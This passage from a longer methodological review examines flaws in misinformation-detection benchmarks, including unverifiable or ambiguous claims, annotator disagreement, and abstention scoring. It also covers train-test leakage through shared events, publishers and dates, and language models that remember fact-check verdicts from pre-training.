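The results for individual datasets are rough. If 75% of a sample of 42 claims are feasible, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The annotators also agreed on only 76.9% of the claims they shared (a kappa of 0.52). A majority vote wouldn't settle these disagreements well, because one annotator who thinks of a second context that fits the claim has shown that it is ambiguous, even if the others missed it. Thibault and colleagues therefore counted ties between two annotators once as infeasible and once as feasible, and used the average. Many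 datasets still had a large share of infeasible claims when ties were counted as feasible.

The result also depends on how strict the annotators are. Pelrine and colleagues had earlier compiled LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 more recent PolitiFact statements, and three annotators labelled all of them. They found 927 Possible to check, 581 Hard (important context is missing, but a check might still succeed) and 449 Impossible. Only 23% were Impossible, so LIAR-New would have passed the 75% threshold on these labels, although it failed in the later survey.

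Feasibility predicts a detector's performance on a whole dataset better than on a single claim. When Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4o with web search on 300 claims from each dataset, its scores tended to be higher on datasets with more feasible claims (a correlation of 0.56). For individual claims, feasibility was barely better than chance at predicting whether the verdict would match the label. A detector can correctly guess the intended context of a vague claim or misjudge a clear one. The correlation may also come from claim complexity, since complicated claims can be harder both to pin down and to check.

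### How impossible claims reverse a ranking

Pelrine and colleagues used their labels to compare GPT-4 and RoBERTa-large as detectors on LIAR-New. GPT-4 had to answer 0 or 1 without seeing any training items. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, had been trained on LIAR.

| Macro F1 | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 68.8 |
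| RoBERTa-large | 57.3 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than RoBERTa-large on verifiable claims, but 13 points lower on unverifiable ones. RoBERTa-large could not determine which senator a statement was about. Pelrine and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns in PolitiFact's material that go with certain labels but wouldn't carry over to other data. The unverifiable claims helped to reduce GPT-4's lead on the full dataset to under five points.

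### The filter used before ClearFacts

Before the audit that produced ClearFacts, Seo and colleagues gave each statement, without its source document, to Llama 3.1 405B and asked the model to classify it as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable. They kept only the verifiable statements, discarding about 42%. A separate step removed another 3% that copied the document almost word for word. When they later ran the filter on 100 statements from each of the 14 datasets, it rejected from 6 (in Reveal) to 85 (in RAGTruth).

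The figure of 42% overstates how many statements were unverifiable. Seo and colleagues wanted a clean set and were willing to lose some verifiable statements, so their prompt instructed the model to label a statement verifiable only if there was no doubt. The model also had less information than the detectors would have. For example, it rejected "Employees have 52 days to accept", but a detector that receives the source document may easily identify which employees and which offer the sentence refers to.

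A filter should therefore have access to whatever the detector can read. *ContextClaim* (2026) applies a similar idea to claim detection, the stage at which fact-checkers choose what to check. Because wording that looks specific can be misleading, it looks up the people, organisations and events in a claim and summarises the results before classifying the claim as verifiable or not.

### The ambiguous items in GrayFacts

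All 159 items that the ClearFacts audit found ambiguous had passed this filter. Seo and colleagues collected them in a separate dataset, GrayFacts, and sorted them by the main source of ambiguity.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement is about Terry Richardson, but the document mentions only "Richardson" |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | Does "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" count as an apology? |
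| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the phonetic symbol ɲ stands for the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Does a document that gives 1000.3 support a statement that says 1000? |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Most of these examples are ambiguous only because the task is to decide whether a particular document supports the statement. Anyone could search the web to find out which Richardson took the photographs. Benchmark builders could probably settle many of the knowledge and numerical cases, which make up 30% of the total, by stating whether general knowledge is allowed and how much rounding is acceptable.

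Detectors scored extremely low on GrayFacts when Seo and colleagues used the original labels. OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, compared with 85.4 on ClearFacts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 on GrayFacts. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source datasets follow different conventions for labeling borderline cases. The selection of items must also have lowered the scores. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four language models had contradicted its label with a plausible argument, so similar models were bound to contradict many of the same labels.

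Comparing the models' verdicts with each other, rather than with the labels, is more informative. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the items in ClearFacts but only 69.2% of those in GrayFacts.

### Valid reasoning that contradicts the label

Detectors that explain their verdicts can give a reasonable answer and still have it scored as wrong. One claim in MM-COVID, a dataset about the pandemic, is that Donald Trump was wrong to say lupus patients aren't vulnerable to COVID-19. The label is False, which fits Trump's statement but not the claim contradicting it. The detector called the claim true and was marked wrong.

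The LIAR-New audit described earlier measured how often this happens. Its two annotators also read "wrong" answers on MM-COVID, again from GPT-4 with web search, and on FEVER, from GPT-3.5 with web search.

| Dataset | "Wrong" answers read | Reasoning valid | Reasoning invalid | Uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| FEVER | 100 | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| MM-COVID | 70 | 39 | 3 | 28 |

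Answers that matched the label rarely had invalid reasoning. The annotators agreed on only one such case among 100 on LIAR-New, and on none on MM-COVID. Accuracy therefore tends to understate how often a detector that explains its answers gives a valid one. If such a detector matched 70 of 100 labels and 55% of its other answers were valid, readers would accept 86 or 87 of its answers. A trained classifier gives no reasoning to assess when its answer differs from the label, and Thibault and colleagues conclude that labels alone aren't enough to compare the two kinds of detector.

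The exact counts are less certain than this conclusion. On LIAR-New, the annotators initially agreed on only 60 of the 100 cases and settled the rest by discussion. They also knew the detector's argument when they judged each case, which may have made them lenient. MM-COVID labels the headline "These are 6 of the main differences between flu and coronavirus" as true. The detector classified it as false on the ground that there are more than six differences, and Thibault and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the claim and its label. But "6 of the main differences" doesn't imply that there are only six, so this looks more like a mistake by the detector.

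Reading every explanation takes a lot of work, so Thibault and colleagues tried to automate it with a contradiction score. GPT-4 compared the detector's explanation with the professional fact-check of the same claim and rated how much they contradicted each other from 0 to 10. They instructed it not to count a different reading of the claim, or a different time period, as a contradiction. They considered an explanation acceptable if it scored 3 or less.

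On LIAR-New, the contradiction score agreed with the human judgements 68% of the time. Thibault and colleagues point out that the annotators initially agreed with each other only 60% of the time, but the annotators could also answer "uncertain", and the 68% leaves out the uncertain cases. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 3 because it fitted the human judgements best. Of the 85 "wrong" answers that the annotators clearly judged valid or invalid, 55 were valid, so a program that accepted every explanation would have been right 65% of the time. The score is at best slightly better than that, and Thibault and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure.

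### Adding the missing context

Benchmark builders can repair some unverifiable items by supplying the missing information. Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, looked for the most important missing detail in each of the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements in LIAR-New. In 97.2% of cases, the detail was one of five things: a speaker or other person, a place, a date, the subject or surrounding text, or a picture or other non-textual evidence.

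Where to look for a missing detail depends on the type of detail. A search can probably find the CBS report behind a statement about arrests after "the Buffalo shooting", but only the person who encountered the statement "We need filibuster reform, and I've always been very clear about that" can say who made it.

Orlovskiy and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge the statements with different amounts of context, and allowed it to decline.

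| Context | Macro F1 | Statements with a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 16.7% |
| Speaker, place and date | 79.6 | 20.1% |
| The answer to a question GPT-4 asked | 85.4 | 22.7% |
| PolitiFact's article without the verdict | 96.7 | 69.4% |

In the third condition, a second copy of GPT-4 played the user and answered from PolitiFact's article, so it may have revealed more than a real user would know. The second condition is the most relevant for benchmark builders because fact-checkers often publish the added details anyway. Those details improved the score by eight points, but GPT-4 still gave no verdict on four fifths of the statements. Adding the speaker's name also has a drawback, because a trained classifier can learn whose statements are usually labeled False.

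### A "not enough information" class

A benchmark can also keep the items as they are and let detectors answer that the information is insufficient, as AVeriTeC does with its label Not Enough Evidence. Such a label can cover both clear claims on which the evidence is inconclusive and claims too vague for any evidence to settle. It can also reward a bad search. In AVeriTeC's baseline, a verifier that finds nothing relevant answers Not Enough Evidence and is marked correct if that is the label.

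A vaguely defined class can distort scores considerably. CT-FAN-22, a dataset of news articles, uses the label "Other" for uncertain or unverified material. Pelrine and colleagues thought the class so poorly defined that they counted all their detectors' answers on these articles as wrong. Excluding these articles raised GPT-4's accuracy on the English part from 67.8% to 71.4%. Its macro F1 rose much more, from 42.8 to 58.6, because macro F1 is the average of the four classes' F1 scores and the score for "Other" had been zero.

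### Keeping the spread of answers

If an item has several defensible verdicts, the benchmark can record every annotator's answer instead of choosing one. Suppose three annotators call a claim supported and two call it refuted. Scoring against the majority gives 1 point for "supported" and 0 for "refuted". *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring the detector against each annotator separately and averaging the results, which gives 0.6 for "supported" and 0.4 for "refuted". When all five annotators agree, the scores are still 1 and 0, so mistakes on clear items lower a detector's score the most.

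Resnick and colleagues consider it justified to score detectors against annotators' labels if the question has no objective answer, or if an error on an obvious item does more harm than an error on a borderline one. If the objective answer is known, detectors should be scored against it. If the answer is objective but unknown and all errors are equally harmful, they show that no method of using annotators is reliable. A panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even when a single annotator would have ranked them correctly.

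The method suits the claim about the drinking age, because annotators who think of Britain and those who think of America are both right. It doesn't help with the claim about the unnamed senator, because annotators could only guess who was meant, and averaging their answers would still produce a guess.

Averaging also requires several independent judgements per item, and labels taken from a fact-checking site usually come with just one. Thorne and colleagues collected five judgements for every Wikipedia section that seemed to contain evidence, but merged them into a single label with a statistical model. Of the conflicts they counted, about a sixth were between "supported" and "refuted". In the rest, one side thought the section didn't settle the claim, so much of the disagreement was about whether the evidence was sufficient.

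Disagreement is only an indirect sign of ambiguity, since careless annotators disagree too. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents a dataset of 1,645 examples for studying whether one sentence follows from another. Individual crowd workers could recognise ambiguous sentences, and ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. An auditor can therefore ask annotators directly whether they see a second reading.

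### Deleting the items or scoring abstention

The simplest remedy is to delete unverifiable items, but identifying them is error-prone. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual comparison of language models as fact-checkers, describes a filter for claims that are truncated or depend on an image or video. GPT-3.5 checked every claim and wrongly flagged many verifiable ones. GPT-4 then rechecked the flagged claims, which cost much less than running it on the whole dataset.

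Even a filter that removed unverifiable claims perfectly would make the benchmark easier than real use. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that real statements are often unclear or not self-contained, and users will submit them to a detector anyway. A good detector should flag these statements as unverifiable, and a benchmark that excludes them can't test whether it does.

The benchmark can instead keep these items, mark them as unverifiable, and score separately whether detectors abstain on them. When Pelrine and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or lacked context, it declined to judge about 61% of the Hard statements, 27% of the Possible ones and 68% of the Impossible ones, so it still gave a verdict on nearly a third of the statements that nobody could check.

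Abstention also has a drawback on the Possible statements. The figures below are per 100 statements, calculated from the accuracy and number of refusals that Pelrine and colleagues report.

| GPT-4 on Possible statements | Matches the label | Contradicts the label | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to answer | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| May decline | 69 | 4 | 27 |

GPT-4 avoided about five errors by declining to answer, but it also lost 22 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. The usual scores don't show this tradeoff if they cover only the answers a detector gave.

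On LIAR, GPT-4's F1 rose from 66.5 to 82.0 when it was free to decline, but it declined 914 statements, roughly three quarters of the test set. Many of these may have been impossible to check. LIAR doesn't mark which statements are verifiable, so the higher score doesn't show whether GPT-4 was sensibly cautious or just avoided difficult statements.

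## Events, sources and dates shared by training and test data

Researchers usually split a benchmark into training and test sets at random. This is sound if the items are independent, but builders of misinformation benchmarks often collect items in batches. A batch might be dozens of posts about one event, thousands of articles from one publisher, or all the false items from one year. Items in a batch tend to have the same label, and a random split puts some of each batch on both sides. The classifier can then learn which label goes with which batch, and it will get the test items right even if it can't tell true from false. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no bearing on whether an item is true. Train-test leakage is the overlap between training and test items that lets a shortcut raise the test score.

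### How items come to share a label

The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker in a car crash in 2013. According to Wu and Hooi, the dataset contains 80 posts about it. Walker's name appears in 78 of them. All 80 have the label True, and they make up more than a fifth of the posts with that label.

Wu and Hooi set aside a tenth of Twitter15 for validation and divided the rest three to one between training and testing. A random split in those proportions would put about 54 of the Walker posts in the training set and 18 in the test set. A classifier will learn from the training posts to associate "paul walker" with the label True, and it will get the 18 test posts right. It would probably give the same label to a post claiming that Walker had faked his death. The test set has about 335 posts, so those 18 account for about five points of accuracy.

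Events with more than five posts that share keywords account for over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16. In PHEME, the five largest events cover 96% of the posts that Wu and Hooi sampled.

In collections of news articles, the batch is usually a publisher. ISOT, a popular dataset of 44,898 articles, takes all its real articles from the news agency Reuters and its fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found the agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. ISOT also records each article's subject, and the two classes have no subjects in common. A classifier that read only the subject field classified every test article correctly.

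A classifier can use dates as a shortcut when a dataset's builders collect the classes at different times. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several older collections with posts from news accounts. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) searched Twitter15 for the candidates in the 2016 US election. They found 28 posts with "Clinton" and 44 with "Trump", all labelled as unverified rumours or non-rumours. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to rule out the labels "true" and "false" for any post that mentions Trump.

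Random splits were standard practice. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) lists 20 papers from 2020 to 2022 that used them on Twitter15, Twitter16, PHEME or Weibo, a collection of posts from the Chinese platform of the same name.

### Searching for copies

The simplest check is to look for test items that also appear in the training set. To find exact copies, the auditor converts every text to lower case, removes links, punctuation and extra spaces, and compares the results. When Verma did this with a random split of ISOT, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) matched an article in the training set.

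Levenshtein distance can be used to find near-copies. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, one Twitter15 post begins "r.i.p to the driver who died with paul walker", and another is identical except that it has "that" in place of "who". Their distance is 3, because two letters change and one is added. Mu and colleagues counted a test post as similar to a training post if the distance was within 20, which they equate with two or three different words.

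They ran this search on random splits and on chronological splits, where the classifier is trained on the oldest 70% of posts and tested on the newest 20%. The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of correct and incorrect predictions when posts were sorted into two classes.

| Dataset | Near-copies in random test set | Accuracy, random split | Same, leaving out near-copies | Accuracy, chronological split |
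|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 35 of 149 | 91.9% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| Twitter16 | 26 of 83 | 94.0% | 93.0% | 58.5% |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 | 87.1% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Weibo | 129 of 933 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 89.4% |

BERT classified all 35 near-copies in Twitter15 correctly. Leaving them out lowers its accuracy by only 2.4 points, while the chronological split lowers it by more than 34, so near-copies explain little of the larger drop. Posts that describe the same event in different words probably explain more, but a search for similar spelling can't find them.

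Any copy that crosses the split should count as a failure, since it is easy to fix by keeping one version or putting all versions in the same set. A clean result shows only that the classifier can't score by recognising whole texts, and it depends on the threshold. A distance of 20 is very loose for a 22-character post like "Right now in #ferguson" and very strict for a news article that another site has lightly rewritten. An auditor can set the threshold as a percentage of the text's length and read a sample of the matches.

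Repeated posts can also multiply a labelling mistake. Twitter16 contains 12 identical copies and 5 near-copies of a tweet that says Steve Jobs was adopted and had a Syrian biological father. The tweet is correct about Jobs, but every copy is labelled False. Pelrine and colleagues point out that this makes "steve" a strong sign of falsehood. A classifier that learns this pattern gets a higher score by repeating the labelling error.

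### The keyword test

Another way to find shortcuts is to give a classifier far too little information to judge the truth and see how well it does. Thibault and colleagues took the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding words such as "the" and "of". They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to predict the label from those words alone, with trees up to 20 levels deep. For comparison, they calculated the macro F1 of random guesses made in proportion to class size, which is about 50 for two classes.

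A dataset fails if the forest scores far above chance. Thibault and colleagues set no exact cut-off, but their decisions suggest a rough one. They flagged the claim datasets on which the forest beat chance by about 11 points (CoAID) or more, and passed those on which it beat chance by less than 4.

Checking which words a detector relies on for a high score often reveals flaws in the dataset. In TruthSeeker2023, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled False, as are 99.6% of those that mention Biden, compared with 37% of those that mention Trump. In IFND, a set of Indian news items, 99.8% of the items containing "fact" are labelled false, probably because the builders took false items from the headlines of fact-checks.

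The test can easily miss shortcuts because it checks only 40 words. If a dataset covers hundreds of small events, few of their names will be among the most frequent words, although each name may predict a label perfectly. It is therefore useful to also train a simple classifier on all the words and compare it with a much more powerful one. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) did this in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, using FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles checked by PolitiFact and GossipCop, which covers celebrity news. A word-count classifier using only the titles was right about 78% of the time, compared with 81% for a BERT-based classifier using titles and articles. The word-count classifier's strongest signs of unreliable news were mostly celebrities' names.

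Deleting words that identify the source doesn't necessarily help. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates from ISOT, and a classifier based on word counts still had an F1 of 0.981 for the fake class. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that most influenced the classifier and retrained it, and the F1 was 0.926. Many of the strongest clues came from house style: "said" and the days of the week for Reuters, and "video" and "getty" (from picture credits) for the other sites.

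### The date test

Twitter derives each tweet's ID number from the time of posting, so the first few digits give a rough date. Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on only these digits. With four classes of equal size, random guessing would get a macro F1 of about 25. On Twitter15, the forest scored 72.1 from two digits and 80.1 from three. On Twitter16, it came close to the best published result.

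Thibault and colleagues repeated the test with two classes on the 19 datasets, of the 45 they examined in depth, that had tweet IDs or dates. They used the first three digits of the tweet ID or the number of days since the dataset's earliest item. They flagged ten datasets, which scored 61.5 or higher, and passed the rest, which scored 53.7 or lower. The table lists every dataset that failed the keyword test, the date test or both. A dash means there is no published score.

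| Dataset | Keyword score | Date score |
|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| IFND | 82.2 | – |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | – |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | 72.2 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | – |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Celebrity | 64.0 | – |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CT-FAN | 62.2 | – |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| FibVID | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| X-Fact | 45.8 | 61.5 |
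| Rumors | 45.6 | 74.2 |
| ClaimsKG | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| MediaEval | – | 72.2 |

These scores make it risky to compare a trained classifier with a language model on the same data. GPT-4, which had no training on these datasets' labels and no web search in this test, scored 66.5 on Twitter15 and 55.8 on Twitter16. A program that knows only the date beats it by 19 and 40 points. (GPT-4 may also have remembered some verdicts from its pre-training, which would make its own scores too high.)

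A dataset that does fairly well on the date test can still leak. On PHEME, Pelrine and colleagues scored 25.6 using two digits and 43.5 using three, compared with 26.8 for random guessing, and they considered the problem mild. But PHEME consists of posts about a handful of events, and scores fall sharply when the test posts are about an event that isn't in the training data.

If the dates in a dataset reveal which items are false, builders can replace the true items with new ones from the same weeks as the false ones. Pelrine and colleagues recommend replacing the true items because false ones are usually harder to find. The replacement removes the date as a clue, but a detector can still recognize an often-repeated false story by its keywords.

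### Splitting by event

Keyword and date tests show that a shortcut exists. To find out how much detectors depend on it, the auditor has to retrain them on a split that makes it useless. For events, this means putting all posts about the same event in either the training set or the test set. Wu and Hooi did this for three datasets that came with event numbers. They tested eight detectors and averaged each one's accuracy over 20 runs. Some of the detectors read only the post, while others also used the comments or the way the post had spread.

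| Dataset | Accuracy, events mixed | Accuracy, events kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

With four classes of about equal size, guessing would get 25%. The detectors date from 2018 to 2020 and their scores are outdated, but the datasets haven't changed, and a newer classifier trained on a random split could exploit the same clues. The drop on PHEME is smaller, probably because its annotators judged each post separately, so knowing the event doesn't determine the label.

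The result also depends on which event the auditor holds out. Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four of PHEME's five largest events and tested it on the fifth, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Its macro F1 over three classes was 29.0, compared with 87.7 on a random split. Mu and colleagues held out each of PHEME's nine events in turn and asked only whether a post was a rumour. BERT's average score fell from 84.8 to 70.7. Holding out every event in turn is safer than relying on one, though the easier task in the second study may also explain part of the difference between the two drops.

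Splitting training and test data by event doesn't remove other shortcuts. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on only the number of reactions a post received and the length of time over which they arrived. With events separated, it classified 55.6% of Twitter16 posts correctly, well above the best of the eight detectors. One of the collections merged into Twitter16 had contributed only true posts, which spread quickly and drew few reactions. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, the same forest was barely better than guessing.

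Accounts may be another shortcut. Wu and Hooi built a detector that also uses an author's other posts, and it outscored the best of the eight by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16. They observed that for most accounts in Twitter15, all posts have the same label. Their split separates events but not accounts, so the detector could have gained some of those points by recognising authors from the training set.

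### Splitting by publisher

When articles are labeled according to their publisher, the training and test sets should contain different publishers. Zhou and colleagues used the 2018 version of NELA, a collection of news articles, each labeled with its site's reliability rating. They divided the sites at random into training, development and test sets, repeated this five times, and compared the results with those from a random split of the articles.

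| Classifier | Articles split at random | Sites kept apart (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Word weights, title only | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

RoBERTa's accuracy with titles and articles varied from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites were in the training set. Guessing would get 50%. RoBERTa did best on sites that resembled a training site with the same label. A single split by publisher is therefore a poor basis for comparing two classifiers, because accuracy can differ much more between splits than between the classifiers.

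Some datasets can't be split by publisher. Every real article in ISOT comes from Reuters, so keeping publishers apart would leave either the training set or the test set without any real articles. Testing whether a classifier trained on ISOT would recognise accurate reporting by another publisher therefore requires outside data. Verma trained three classifiers on ISOT and tested them on LIAR's short political statements, where none was as accurate as always answering "real". This test changes both the source and the length of the text, so it can't show which caused the failure.

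### Splitting by time

A chronological split uses only the posts' dates, so nobody has to identify the events. It still keeps most events from appearing in both training and test data, because posts about an event usually appear within a short period. When Mu and colleagues split the four rumour datasets by time, similar posts made up 2% to 7% of the test sets, compared with 14% to 31% under random splits.

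Splitting posts by date is harder when the classes come from different periods. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the two classes that Mu and colleagues compared don't overlap in time, so the newest 20% of posts would all have the same label. They instead sorted each class by date separately and put the newest 20% of each into the test set. The test set then contains both classes, but the date could still be a clue to the label, so the date test is still necessary.

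Splitting by time also does little to stop classifiers from recognising publishers, whose style changes slowly. On ISOT, Verma found almost no difference between a chronological and a random split once the share of fake articles was the same. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on NELA articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019, and its accuracy did not clearly decline as the gap grew. A benchmark can therefore pass the chronological test even if its classifiers do little more than recognise publishers. The auditor has to choose the split based on where the labels came from, and a dataset with several kinds of batch needs several splits.

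There is no agreement on how large a drop counts as failing. A sensible rule is that a benchmark meant to compare detectors fails if their ranking changes or if the drop is larger than the differences between them.

### How much of the drop is leakage

Splitting the data by event, publisher or period reduces the overlap between training and test data, but it also changes the test set's topics and often its mix of classes. The new topics may be harder. Some of the drop in performance would then have occurred without any leakage.

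The mix of classes is the easiest factor to control for. Verma trained a word-count classifier on some of ISOT's subjects and tested it on others. Its F1 for the fake class fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46% to 12%. The classifier still caught 95% of the roughly 1,310 fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the roughly 9,710 real ones. That comes to about 1,245 correct flags and 530 false alarms, or a precision of 0.70. Verma then scored the same predictions on random subsets of the real articles that restored the original share of fakes. At the same error rate, there would be only about 84 false alarms, and the average F1 was 0.943. The change in class mix therefore accounted for nearly 14 of the 18 points lost.

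After the same correction, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, still shows a much larger drop. On the random split, it scored 0.999 and the word-count classifier scored 0.991. On new subjects, with the share of fakes restored, DistilBERT scored 0.689 and the word-count classifier scored 0.943. DistilBERT's validation articles came from the same subjects as its training data, so its score of 0.9995 on them did not reveal the drop. A researcher choosing between the two by their random-split scores, as is usual, would have picked the one that did worse on new subjects.

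Running a chronological split in both directions gives some indication of whether recent topics are simply harder. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on the oldest posts and tested them on the newest (forwards), then did the reverse (backwards). On Twitter15, the accuracy of a detector that follows how comments spread fell from 83.8% to 41.5% forwards and 49.8% backwards. Because accuracy fell sharply in both directions, harder recent topics can't be the main reason. On Weibo 20, a Chinese dataset covering 2016 to 2020, the accuracy of a detector that reads posts and comments fell from 95.9% to 85.0% forwards but only to 94.0% backwards. Both directions remove the overlap in time, so most of the forward drop must have another cause. Mu and colleagues suggest that old rumours recur,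 which would help a detector trained on newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether classifiers memorise publishers in NELA. They shuffled the reliability ratings among the sites and retrained the classifiers on a random split of articles, so a classifier could do well only by recognising each site and remembering its arbitrary label. RoBERTa was still right 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% with the real ratings. Identifying sites is therefore enough to produce almost the whole score, although RoBERTa could have relied on other clues when the ratings were real.

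To separate leakage from difficulty, an auditor would have to keep the test items fixed and change only the training set. In Twitter15, for example, 40 of the Walker posts could serve as test items. One classifier would train on the other 40 and on posts about other events. A second would train on the same data, except that true posts about other events would replace those 40. Both would have the same test items, training set size and class mix, so any difference in accuracy would come from having seen the event. Repeating this for many events would show how much of the random-split score depends on shared events, and the same design works for publishers. The published comparisons between random and separated splits also change the test items, so they can't measure this.

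Even a precise figure for the overlap would not show whether it is a fault, because that depends on what the detector is for. Pelrine and colleagues describe a range of real tasks, from spotting more posts about a known conspiracy theory to judging claims about an event that has just happened. A platform that has already checked a rumour may well want to catch reworded copies of it, and for that purpose the test set should include events from the training set. However, a high score on such a test is little evidence of how well the detector will handle new rumours.

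## Verdicts the language model already knows

A language model may have learned the verdict on a test claim in pre-training, even without the benchmark's training set. Fact-checking organisations publish their articles on the open web, and many add ClaimReview, markup that records the claim and its rating in machine-readable form. Developers gather pre-training text from the same web, so it may include the fact-check of a test claim, news reports of how the matter turned out, and even copies of the benchmark.

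In pre-training, a model adjusts its weights to predict the next words of its training texts. If the word "false" often follows a claim in those texts, the model becomes more likely to produce "false" when the claim appears again. It can then answer correctly from memory, which gives little indication of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

Older benchmarks are the most likely to contain verdicts that a model has already seen in pre-training. The newest claim in AVeriTeC's development set, for example, dates from October 2020. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that the training cutoff of leading models (the date at which their pre-training text ends) is typically 2023 or later.

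A detector with a search engine can still benefit from what its language model remembers, because memory can also improve the search. Some detectors have a model write a passage that might settle the claim, then search for documents that resemble it. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested this method on three fact-verification benchmarks and found that it helped on average only when the benchmark's own evidence implied what the model had written. The model probably already remembered much of this evidence, although a lucky guess would help in the same way.

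### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tested for memorised outcomes by hiding the names in AVeriTeC claims. Without "Russia" or "COVID-19", it should be hard for a model to recall what happened, but the rest of the claim's wording and its structure remain. They used a program that recognises names, places and dates, and left out 241 claims in which it found none. Qwen3-14B had judged the other 2,554 claims without evidence in the earlier macro F1 example, and now judged them again with placeholders for the names. The counts below are again calculated from the published recall.

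| | Right on 819 Supported claims | Right on 1,735 Refuted claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 345 (42.1%) | 1,468 (84.6%) | 71.0% |
| Names hidden | 107 (13.1%) | 1,625 (93.7%) | 67.8% |

Hiding the names cost Qwen 238 correct verdicts on Supported claims but gained it 157 on Refuted ones. The net loss is 81 verdicts, or only 3.2 points of accuracy. Refuted claims outnumber Supported ones by two to one, so a gain of 9 points in their recall offsets most of a 29-point loss on the others:

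0.321 × (−0.291) + 0.679 × 0.091 ≈ −0.032

With the names hidden, Qwen did better on Refuted claims only because it answered "False" to about 92% of all claims. Its accuracy was the same as if it had always answered "Refuted". The change shows in its macro F1, which fell from 0.640 to 0.502. Another model, phi-4, showed the same pattern, with recall on Supported claims falling from 27.7% to 3.9%.

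Hiding names also removes information that any fact-checker would need. Qwen classified "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" as true and the masked version as false, both with certainty. But the masking program had mislabeled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked version described some country developing a vaccine to fight somebody, which is reasonable to classify as false.

To separate memory from lost information, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose pre-training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It can't have memorised those outcomes, so any drop in its recall must come from lost information. Its recall on Supported claims instead rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. They concluded that memorised outcomes caused most of Qwen's drop.

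GPT-2-XL is a weak control, though. Its accuracy on the original claims was 60.6%, below the 67.9% for always answering "Refuted". It answered "True" to 39% of the Supported claims and, by calculation, to about 29% of the Refuted ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Its performance therefore had little room to fall when the names were masked. The rise in its recall also shows that masking can change how often a model answers "True" for reasons unrelated to memory. An opposite shift could explain part of Qwen's drop.

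Lu and Setiawan argued that a general shift towards "False" should affect both classes equally, but Qwen's average probability for "True" fell by 0.279 on Supported claims and by only 0.089 on Refuted ones. However, the probability had much less room to fall on Refuted claims. The share of "True" answers fell from 42% to 13% on Supported claims and from 15% to 6% on Refuted ones, which are proportional reductions of 69% and 59%. The test therefore shows that Qwen's "True" verdicts depend heavily on names, but not how many of those verdicts it had memorised. A better control would hide the names in claims newer than Qwen's training data.

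### Replacing the names

An auditor can avoid unanswerable claims by using invented names instead of placeholders and changing the evidence to match. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiveFact* with a monthly updated collection of news claims whose labels can depend on the date of the evidence. They had a language model rewrite each claim together with its evidence and background, for example turning "Trump" into "Wannetta". The correct verdict stays the same, so a detector that relies on the evidence should give the same answer to both versions.

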